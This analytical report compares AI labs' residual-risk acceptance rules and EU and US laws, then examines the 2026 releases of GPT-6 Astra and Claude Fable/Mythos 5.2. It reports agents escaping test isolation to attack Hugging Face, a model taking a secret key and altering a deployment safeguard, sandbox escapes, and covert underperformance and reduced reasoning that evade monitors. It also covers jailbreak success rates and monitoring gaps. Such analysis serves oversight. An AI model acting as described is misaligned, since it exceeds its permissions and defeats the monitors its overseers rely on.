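OpenAI also chooses how to measure each safeguard and what threshold it must reach. The suggested measurements include the resources red teamers need to succeed, the time it takes to patch a new jailbreak, and the number of accounts a tester can open without detection. These answer the objection to the scorecard because they test the safeguard itself. However, the framework gives no values for the thresholds. An advisory group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards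 or different release conditions.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the new version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that its sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both points are right. The 2023 rule was precise but used the wrong measurement. The 2025 rule calls for the right measurements but doesn't commit OpenAI to a result. For row A, a company could read "sufficiently minimize" as one event in 80 years or one in 10,000 years.

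### The governance framework of 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union. It sorts models into risk tiers by capability, and the middle CBRN tier repeats the definition of High for biology and chemistry almost word for word. Its treatment of residual risk is closer to a risk register than the 2025 framework's was, since OpenAI considers the "scale and probability of harm" that remains and adds a safety margin. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards bring it down.

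Scale and probability mean the same as impact and likelihood. OpenAI doesn't explain how staff should combine them, and it sets no limit on either. It estimates both for CBRN, cyber attacks and loss of control. For harmful manipulation, it has no tiers yet and relies mostly on monitoring after release.

OpenAI's two current frameworks also set very different thresholds for severe harm. The 2025 Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the newer governance framework, the examples start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If row A meant an attack that killed 200 people, it would count as severe under the governance framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI nevertheless calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious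 risks, and the governance framework applies relevant parts of it to particular regulations.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, gives early guidelines for safety cases and states that a framework to codify them is still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards from research to external release.

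The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not define that standard. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so the company had to work out the standard outside the framework.

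### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to pair each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make CBRN weapons, Anthropic had to apply safeguards that met its AI Safety Level 3 standard before releasing it.

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, moved away from this. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, the main instrument is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models with their safeguards in place and weighs it against the benefits. The "very low but not negligible" rating for chemical and biological weapons came from such a report.

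Assessing overall risk is better in that it catches small risks that add up, but weighing the total against benefits is more problematic. Suppose, with invented figures, that each row A event kills 1,000 people. The filtered model, at 0.0015 events a year, causes 1.5 expected deaths a year, and the unfiltered model, at 0.03 events a year, causes 30. If the model's medical uses save 200 lives a year, a simple test of net benefit would approve either version, even though the filter would save an expected 28.5 lives a year. The comparison therefore has to include every version the developer could release, even those with more safeguards than it would like to pay for.

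The benefits and harms also fall on different people, since the company and its customers gain from a release while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. Comparing total benefits with total harms sets no upper limit on the risk to each person. Few safety regulators would let a chemical plant justify deaths in the next village by the value of its products without such a limit.

Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, staff described scenarios that could lead to catastrophic outcomes and assessed what the model would contribute to each. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario, the risk was critical and Meta would stop development. If it would give significant help without enabling the scenario, the risk was high, and Meta would not release the model until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. A moderate risk, meaning the model would give no significant help,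 was acceptable. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its own five tests for which capabilities to track.

Like the 2025 version, Meta's 2026 Advanced AI Scaling Framework sets out threat models, evaluation methods and deployment thresholds. The 2025 version has the same weakness as OpenAI's scorecard if staff read "moderate" as a description of the model. A filtered model that helps one attacker in twenty still gives that attacker significant help.

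The table lists the criteria. OpenAI has three rows because its two current frameworks use different wording and the 2023 rule is included for comparison.

| Company and document | What staff assess before safeguards | What staff assess after safeguards | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | Capability, against tracked and critical levels | Residual risk, with a safety case at critical levels | Safeguards have reduced the increase in likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, and security for the weights is adequate |
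| OpenAI, 2023 (replaced) | Risk grade from low to critical | The same grade, from the same tests on the safeguarded model | Medium or below |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Capability, against High and Critical | How well each safeguard works, and the residual risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Capability, against risk tiers | Scale and probability of the remaining harm | Residual risk is within acceptable levels, with a safety margin |
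| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Capability, partly on versions without safeguards | Overall risk with safeguards in place | The risk is acceptable in light of the benefits |
| Meta, 2025 version | What the model adds to a catastrophic scenario | The same, with mitigations | Moderate: no significant help towards the scenario |

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is all the harm people would do with a model. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible.

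Some of Google's and OpenAI's capability levels already measure added harm, but against fixed baselines. A newer approach is to judge whether safeguards are good enough by using other companies' current models as the baseline, which changes whenever somebody releases a model.

A strong argument for moving it, which supporters of open release also make, is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. The fourth factor on Google's list reflects the same reasoning.

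Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that holds itself to an absolute standard puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and it cited the competitive disadvantage when it called for common standards (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

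OpenAI's 2025 rules say it may lower its own requirements in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

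These conditions are better than simply pointing to what rivals do, but they leave two gaps. First, a company may lower its requirements to just above those of its weakest rival, so that rival effectively sets the minimum. Second, the conditions apply only to an announced change in requirements. OpenAI's advisory group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, without public notice, in its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient. Google's version does not require public notice at all.

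#### Everyone can point at everyone else

The usual objection is that each developer can cite the others, so nobody is responsible for the total risk. Row A shows how this happens even when every company calculates honestly.

Suppose, as before, that there are three serious attempts a year, of which one in a hundred would succeed without a filter. Four companies release equally capable models, one after another. Each filter fails against 40% of attackers, which is about what a 5% miss rate per try produces over ten independent tries. Attackers try every available model, and the filters fail independently.

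| Models available | Chance that an attacker gets past at least one filter | Events per year | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.0192 | 0.0072 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.0235 | 0.0043 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.0261 | 0.0026 |

The fourth company's release adds about a fifth as much risk as the first, although its filter is no better. After the fourth release, the total is 87% of the 0.03 events a year that would happen with no filters. A limit of, say, 0.005 added events a year would have stopped the first two releases and allowed the last two, because a limit on added risk is easier to meet when the existing risk is higher.

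The result depends on how much the filters have in common. If the same jailbreaks beat all four, an attacker who fails on one model fails on the rest, so the later releases add nothing and the total stays at 0.012 events a year. A developer that argues from marginal risk therefore needs evidence about whether attackers who fail elsewhere would succeed with its model. Google checks whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, which doesn't provide that evidence. Even if a rival's filter fails 40% of the time, adding a model whose filter independently fails 5% of the time raises the number of events from 0.0120 to 0.0129 a year.

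The same reasoning can also lead companies to leave filters off. Suppose two companies each offer an equally capable model with no filter. Either one can correctly report that adding a filter would have no marginal benefit, because attackers would use the other model and the total would stay at 0.03 events a year. If both added filters that failed 5% of the time, the total would fall to about 0.003, a tenth as high.

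Only joint action can solve this problem. Google acknowledges that some of its mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before going further. A News describes the first proposed threshold as a test of whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) among other evaluations. Such an agreement would let a cautious developer wait without falling behind the other signatories. It would not bind a company that stays out, and the problem in row A comes from the least careful developer whose model is good enough.

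A developer could report both absolute and marginal risk, set a ceiling on absolute risk, and use marginal risk to decide only the cases below the ceiling. In the example, a company with a ceiling of 0.005 events a year from its own model would have to improve a filter that fails 40% of the time, whether it released first or last. A company might then have to hold back a model whose release would change very little, but the ceiling would also keep its model from being used to justify the next release.

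### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of rules that bear on residual risk. Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. The other set covers general-purpose models like the one in row A.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must judge acceptable both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system. It must also try controls in a certain order:

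1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider can't eliminate.
3. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same order. For row A, a filter would belong in step two, after the provider had asked whether it could train the model without the dangerous material. "As far as technically feasible" is a demanding standard. Rathi and Radford's token filtering works on small models with a modest loss of ordinary abilities, and under a rule like this one a developer would have to explain why it hadn't tried something similar.

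Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. This resembles ISO's advice to set the risk criteria before scoring the risk, and it is stricter than anything the four AI companies have published about their own thresholds. The Act still lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The Act as passed in 2024 set Article 9 to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

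For general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate that risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. It has an explicit acceptance step:

1. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Where tiers don't suit the risk, it defines another criterion.
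2. It applies the criteria with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment and in how well the safeguards work.
3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. It goes ahead only if they are. Otherwise it takes further measures, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

OpenAI built its governance framework around these steps, which explains the tiers and the safety margin. It also records a justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. The "Reopen if" line in the register entry for row A lists the same conditions.

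If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the justification, it updates the model's report. Every six months, it also reviews whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it may skip a model if its capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. The last exception compares one model with another, so an old justification could stay in use for a long time if each new model is similarly safe to the one before. Google's yearly review doesn't solve this either, because it covers the company's framework and not individual models.

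Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. It must still meet the Act's requirements, but it can show compliance in another way.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the developer:

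- defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
- reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside parties to assess the risk and the mitigations;
- secures unreleased model weights and responds to critical safety incidents.

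The law does set a level of impact. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Row A would qualify. The law sets no acceptable level of likelihood for such a risk, beyond the words "foreseeable and material". It forbids the release of a model that exceeds the developer's own thresholds only if the developer's framework does.

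This gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. A company that promised to release only models graded medium or below would break the law by releasing one graded high, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because its own staff decide what is sufficient. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could be liable for publishing a residual risk figure it knew to be wrong, and would face less legal risk if it published no figure.

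New York nearly wrote an acceptance criterion into law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill on condition that the legislature amended it, and the amendments replaced the ban with requirements modelled on California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but they will still decide for themselves how much residual risk is acceptable.

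## How did OpenAI and Anthropic decide to release their strongest models in 2026?

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. Two months later Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards for different users. Both companies thought their models could do serious damage without safeguards, but decided that the risk remaining with safeguards was acceptable.

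### From "cannot rule out" to release

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
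| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused internal work on the model that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
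| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber uses restricted |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its first conclusion the night before it published, after a few days of tests. OpenAI began adding controls without waiting for proof, which is the right order when a mistake could be severe. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that by 10 August OpenAI was already saying it would eventually release the model, so the open question was when the safeguards would be ready. Two days before the release, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and accepted the residual risk in the same post. Outsiders got the system card, which has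 most of the evidence, on release day.

### An isolation control that failed

OpenAI was also dealing with a failure from July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning known flaws into working attacks, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's August investigation.

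Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the incident because of how it ran the test. Testers have to switch safeguards off to measure inherent risk, so the isolation of the test environment becomes the main control. Anyone keeping a risk register would have listed that isolation as in place and wrongly lowered the likelihood score. OpenAI also had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

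OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That may be true, but those safeguards weren't applied to the work that caused it. Meta had a similar failure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office, describes how a Meta model hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its internet access.

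### What Astra could do before safeguards

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warns that this score may be too high because some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two zero-days during the test.

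The other tests also show a large step up from GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program works without its source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Attack real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
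| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Carry out long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The evidence closest to the Critical definition came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, let it run up to 64 helper agents, and were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser they had tested lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

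Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had more mixed results. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system are a small sample for a definition that requires "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra arguably fell just short of that definition, but rating it too high would have been a safer mistake than rating it too low, because the higher level required more safeguards.

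### Safeguards against malicious users

OpenAI planned for two dangers that would be separate rows in a risk register. Row E is "a user carries out a severe cyber attack with Astra's help", and row F is "Astra attacks an outside system without permission". For row E, OpenAI considered an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in losses.

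The best-known result for row E is that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold drop. Two details affect how to interpret this:

- Other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing.
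- The test covers the model alone, without the classifiers around it. Someone making ten independent tries against the model alone would have about a 59% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI added classifiers that read Astra's internal activity. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the response while a second check decides whether to block it. A separate monitor also reviews conversations. In OpenAI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5's monitor, so most of the measured improvement came from the model's own refusals. OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses more for accounts it considers risky.

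The restriction on access probably did more for row E than any of these. In its default form, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample exploit that proves a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Its completion rate for attack simulations that an organisation authorises on its own systems rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra therefore carries more risk when used through Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI depends on vetting to keep attackers out of the programme. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat and requires members to turn on extra account security.

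OpenAI also tried to break these safeguards. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, but its automated search found new ones that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies then tested the system with access to details a real attacker wouldn't have, including which layer had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that both unlocked a broad range of forbidden help and left the model's abilities intact.

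This is encouraging, though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. Its published work on Astra covers the model's behaviour and reasoning, not jailbreaks. OpenAI expects that any such model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them hard to find.

The safeguards were also tighter in biology, where OpenAI rates Astra High. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

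### Safeguards against the model itself

For row F, OpenAI relied mainly on training Astra to stay within its instructions. It tested this on the hardest ExploitGym problems, adding a tempting shortcut through a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. Astra's work drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's misbehaviour included taking a secret key from a running service without asking and altering a safeguard that blocked a deployment. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

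UK AISI's results were less reassuring. It gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by slipping malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled it out more clearly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often noticed that the setting might be simulated, so UK AISI couldn't say whether it would behave the same way in a real one.

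A monitor also reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its developer interfaces has no such monitoring, and that on some requests through another, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the agent. It also acknowledges that the monitor may miss bad behaviour or intervene only after the harm is done.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

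Models such as Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a decline in monitors' ability to do this among the most important things to know about the release.

According to the system card, when OpenAI told models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of mid-length cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16.1% of them, and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. The card also includes a UK AISI estimate that, without writing any reasoning, Astra solves about half of competition maths problems that take people 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solves about half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to attack a forbidden system and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less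 reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

Monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught every one of those attacks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so a task that needs careful thought should still leave traces. However, when OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of its own systems, the model sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

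Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because a bad answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught under 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the test measured its ability to underperform covertly, not its tendency to do so.

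This finding also affects the inherent risk column. OpenAI kept Astra below Critical in biology because Astra missed the threshold on all four of the current tests, and a model that held back on purpose would get the same scores. The cyber rating doesn't have this problem because Astra did well enough to earn the highest level.

### What "sufficiently minimize" claims

OpenAI said its safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The table sorts the findings by the part of that risk they affect.

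| Finding | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Astra writes exploits far better than earlier models | Raises the inherent likelihood of row E; may raise impact if attackers reach more important systems |
| More refusals, classifiers, vetted access | Lower the likelihood of row E |
| No attacks on the forbidden system, fewer serious flags | Lower the likelihood of row F |
| Monitors that pause an agent | Lower the likelihood of row F if they act before the break-in, and its impact if they act during it |
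| Early access for defenders | Lowers the likelihood of both rows once they patch the flaws |
| Reasoning that is harder to read | Weakens the monitors, and the evidence for every other entry |

Almost all the safeguards affect likelihood and not impact, so the phrase amounts to a claim that severe harm has become unlikely enough.

OpenAI hasn't published a figure for the risk. Its leaders used an internal report on the safeguards to make the decision, and the company withholds some of the report's details because they might help attackers. That is a reasonable excuse for hiding the details of a jailbreak, but it doesn't explain the missing figure.

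The public figures aren't enough to tell whether row E became more or less likely than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the likelihood depends on the share of attempts that get past the refusals and the share of attacks that the model can complete. The first share fell from 41% to 8.5%, while the second rose from 34 to 86 of 226, as measured by Irregular's FrontierCyber results. Multiplying the two changes gives about half the earlier likelihood. But if Astra's refusals were only twice as good against new jailbreaks, the same calculation gives a likelihood about 26% higher than before. Classifiers, restricted access and the number of attackers would also change the result. OpenAI may have better evidence, but a claim that depends this much on one uncertain number should come with a range.

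eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* argues that the loss of monitorability matters more because the same model reached the Critical level. OpenAI answers that the worst findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It considers the model's alignment the main protection and monitoring an extra layer.

This reply is fair for Astra's behaviour on ordinary tasks, but the two layers aren't independent. Some of the evidence for good alignment comes from reading the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra said it suspected a test in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rate of bad behaviour as substantial evidence either way. If Astra behaves well partly because it notices tests, alignment could be worse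 than it looks just as monitoring gets weaker.

Others objected that OpenAI had been too strict. Axios noted that limiting Astra's cyber abilities also stops agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. OpenAI accepts this drawback and expects the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it wants in the long run.

### What has happened since the release

On 9 September OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card to say that finding no failures in a test doesn't show the model will be reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it released two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both rated High in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol controlled its reasoning in 23.2% of the mid-length cases, far less often than Astra, so the problem doesn't affect all the models in the family equally.

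OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In its announcement, the company reported about the same results as before on most alignment tests and fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Its system card also described more signs that the model knew it was being tested and, in some tests, a better ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning. In September OpenAI had said it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that models are aligned. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra is to it.

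### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic first released one model in two versions in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that, without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". Anthropic justified the release by saying that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus, answers instead.

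The split continued with version 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the differences:

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone | Organisations that pass a check for security or life sciences work; business customers can also use it through a code-scanning product |
| Cybersecurity | Blocks high-risk work such as writing exploits; Opus 4.8 answers instead | More permissive |
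| Biology | Blocks most research tasks; Opus 5 answers instead | More permissive |

Mythos 5.2 and Fable have the same weights, so they have the same underlying ability and the same inherent misuse risk, but their residual risks differ. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could find 1,829 security flaws that were already public, and it found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. OpenAI's experience with ExploitBench suggests some caution about such tests, because a model may remember published flaws.

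Anthropic lowers the likelihood of misuse on Fable with a filter that makes each attempt less likely to succeed, and on Mythos with checks on users that reduce the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year seriously try to misuse Fable and 0.5% get past the filter, while five people with bad intentions get access to Mythos and nothing stops them. Five attempts a year would then reach the unprotected model through each version. If one in a hundred of those would cause severe harm, each version would contribute an expected 0.05 severe events a year. Keeping the two estimates up to date takes different work, because Fable's depends on the latest jailbreak test and Mythos's depends on how well Anthropic checks its customers and protects their accounts.

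Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could mean fewer false alarms, more missed harmful requests, or both, so assessors would need to run a new test of the miss rate before keeping Fable's residual likelihood score the same in a risk register.

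Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended the strict filters in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that users who complained about Fable's false alarms should compare it with using Opus all the time, because Anthropic would not have released so strong a model to the public without the filters. His argument depends on the filters being good enough to prevent serious misuse, which the June tests support only in part.

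Fable and Mythos do not have separate risks of acting against their instructions. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they were the same model. It tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

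That looks like a large improvement, but both new versions more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real behaviour harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside tests and research into the model's inner workings. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

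### Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic had used that rating since 14 August, when its second Risk Report raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

The report also revealed that the classifiers meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons had relied partly on those classifiers. Anthropic has since raised that rating too, though not above "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's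 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap probably added less risk than one might expect from the number of chats. In both this case and the one at Hugging Face, a company relied on a control without checking that it covered all the work. Anthropic published its own mistake, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave it credit for disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet.

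*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's three main dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The list omits cyber attacks, although Anthropic's strictest filters on Fable are partly meant to prevent them. Under its framework, OpenAI published a named level for Astra's cyber abilities and the date the model reached it. Anthropic published test scores and a description of the filters, but no matching threshold.

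Automated research has caused the sharpest dispute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report with access to unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for this risk. By August, Anthropic could no longer use its best tests of research tasks to distinguish between strong models, because the tests had become too easy.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the new model remained below its higher threshold for biological weapons, but objected that Anthropic never says what test result would have crossed it. He tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for misalignment. He rejected Anthropic's decision that the model was below the threshold for automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three.

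Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at doubling the rate of progress in AI. In April Anthropic clarified that this means progress in what AI systems can do, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not count. METR's estimate was also for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two models close in ability. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of two, and the range extends to three, so Anthropic has little reason to be confident that it is below the threshold.

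## When should a score escalate a decision, and what is left to judgement?

Escalation means passing a decision to people with more authority when a case meets a set condition. Anthropic's condition for automated research was a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and an outside estimate put the company just short of it, at 1.9 times. We can't conclude much about the risk itself from an estimate so close to the threshold. Such scores are still useful for two purposes that don't need much precision.

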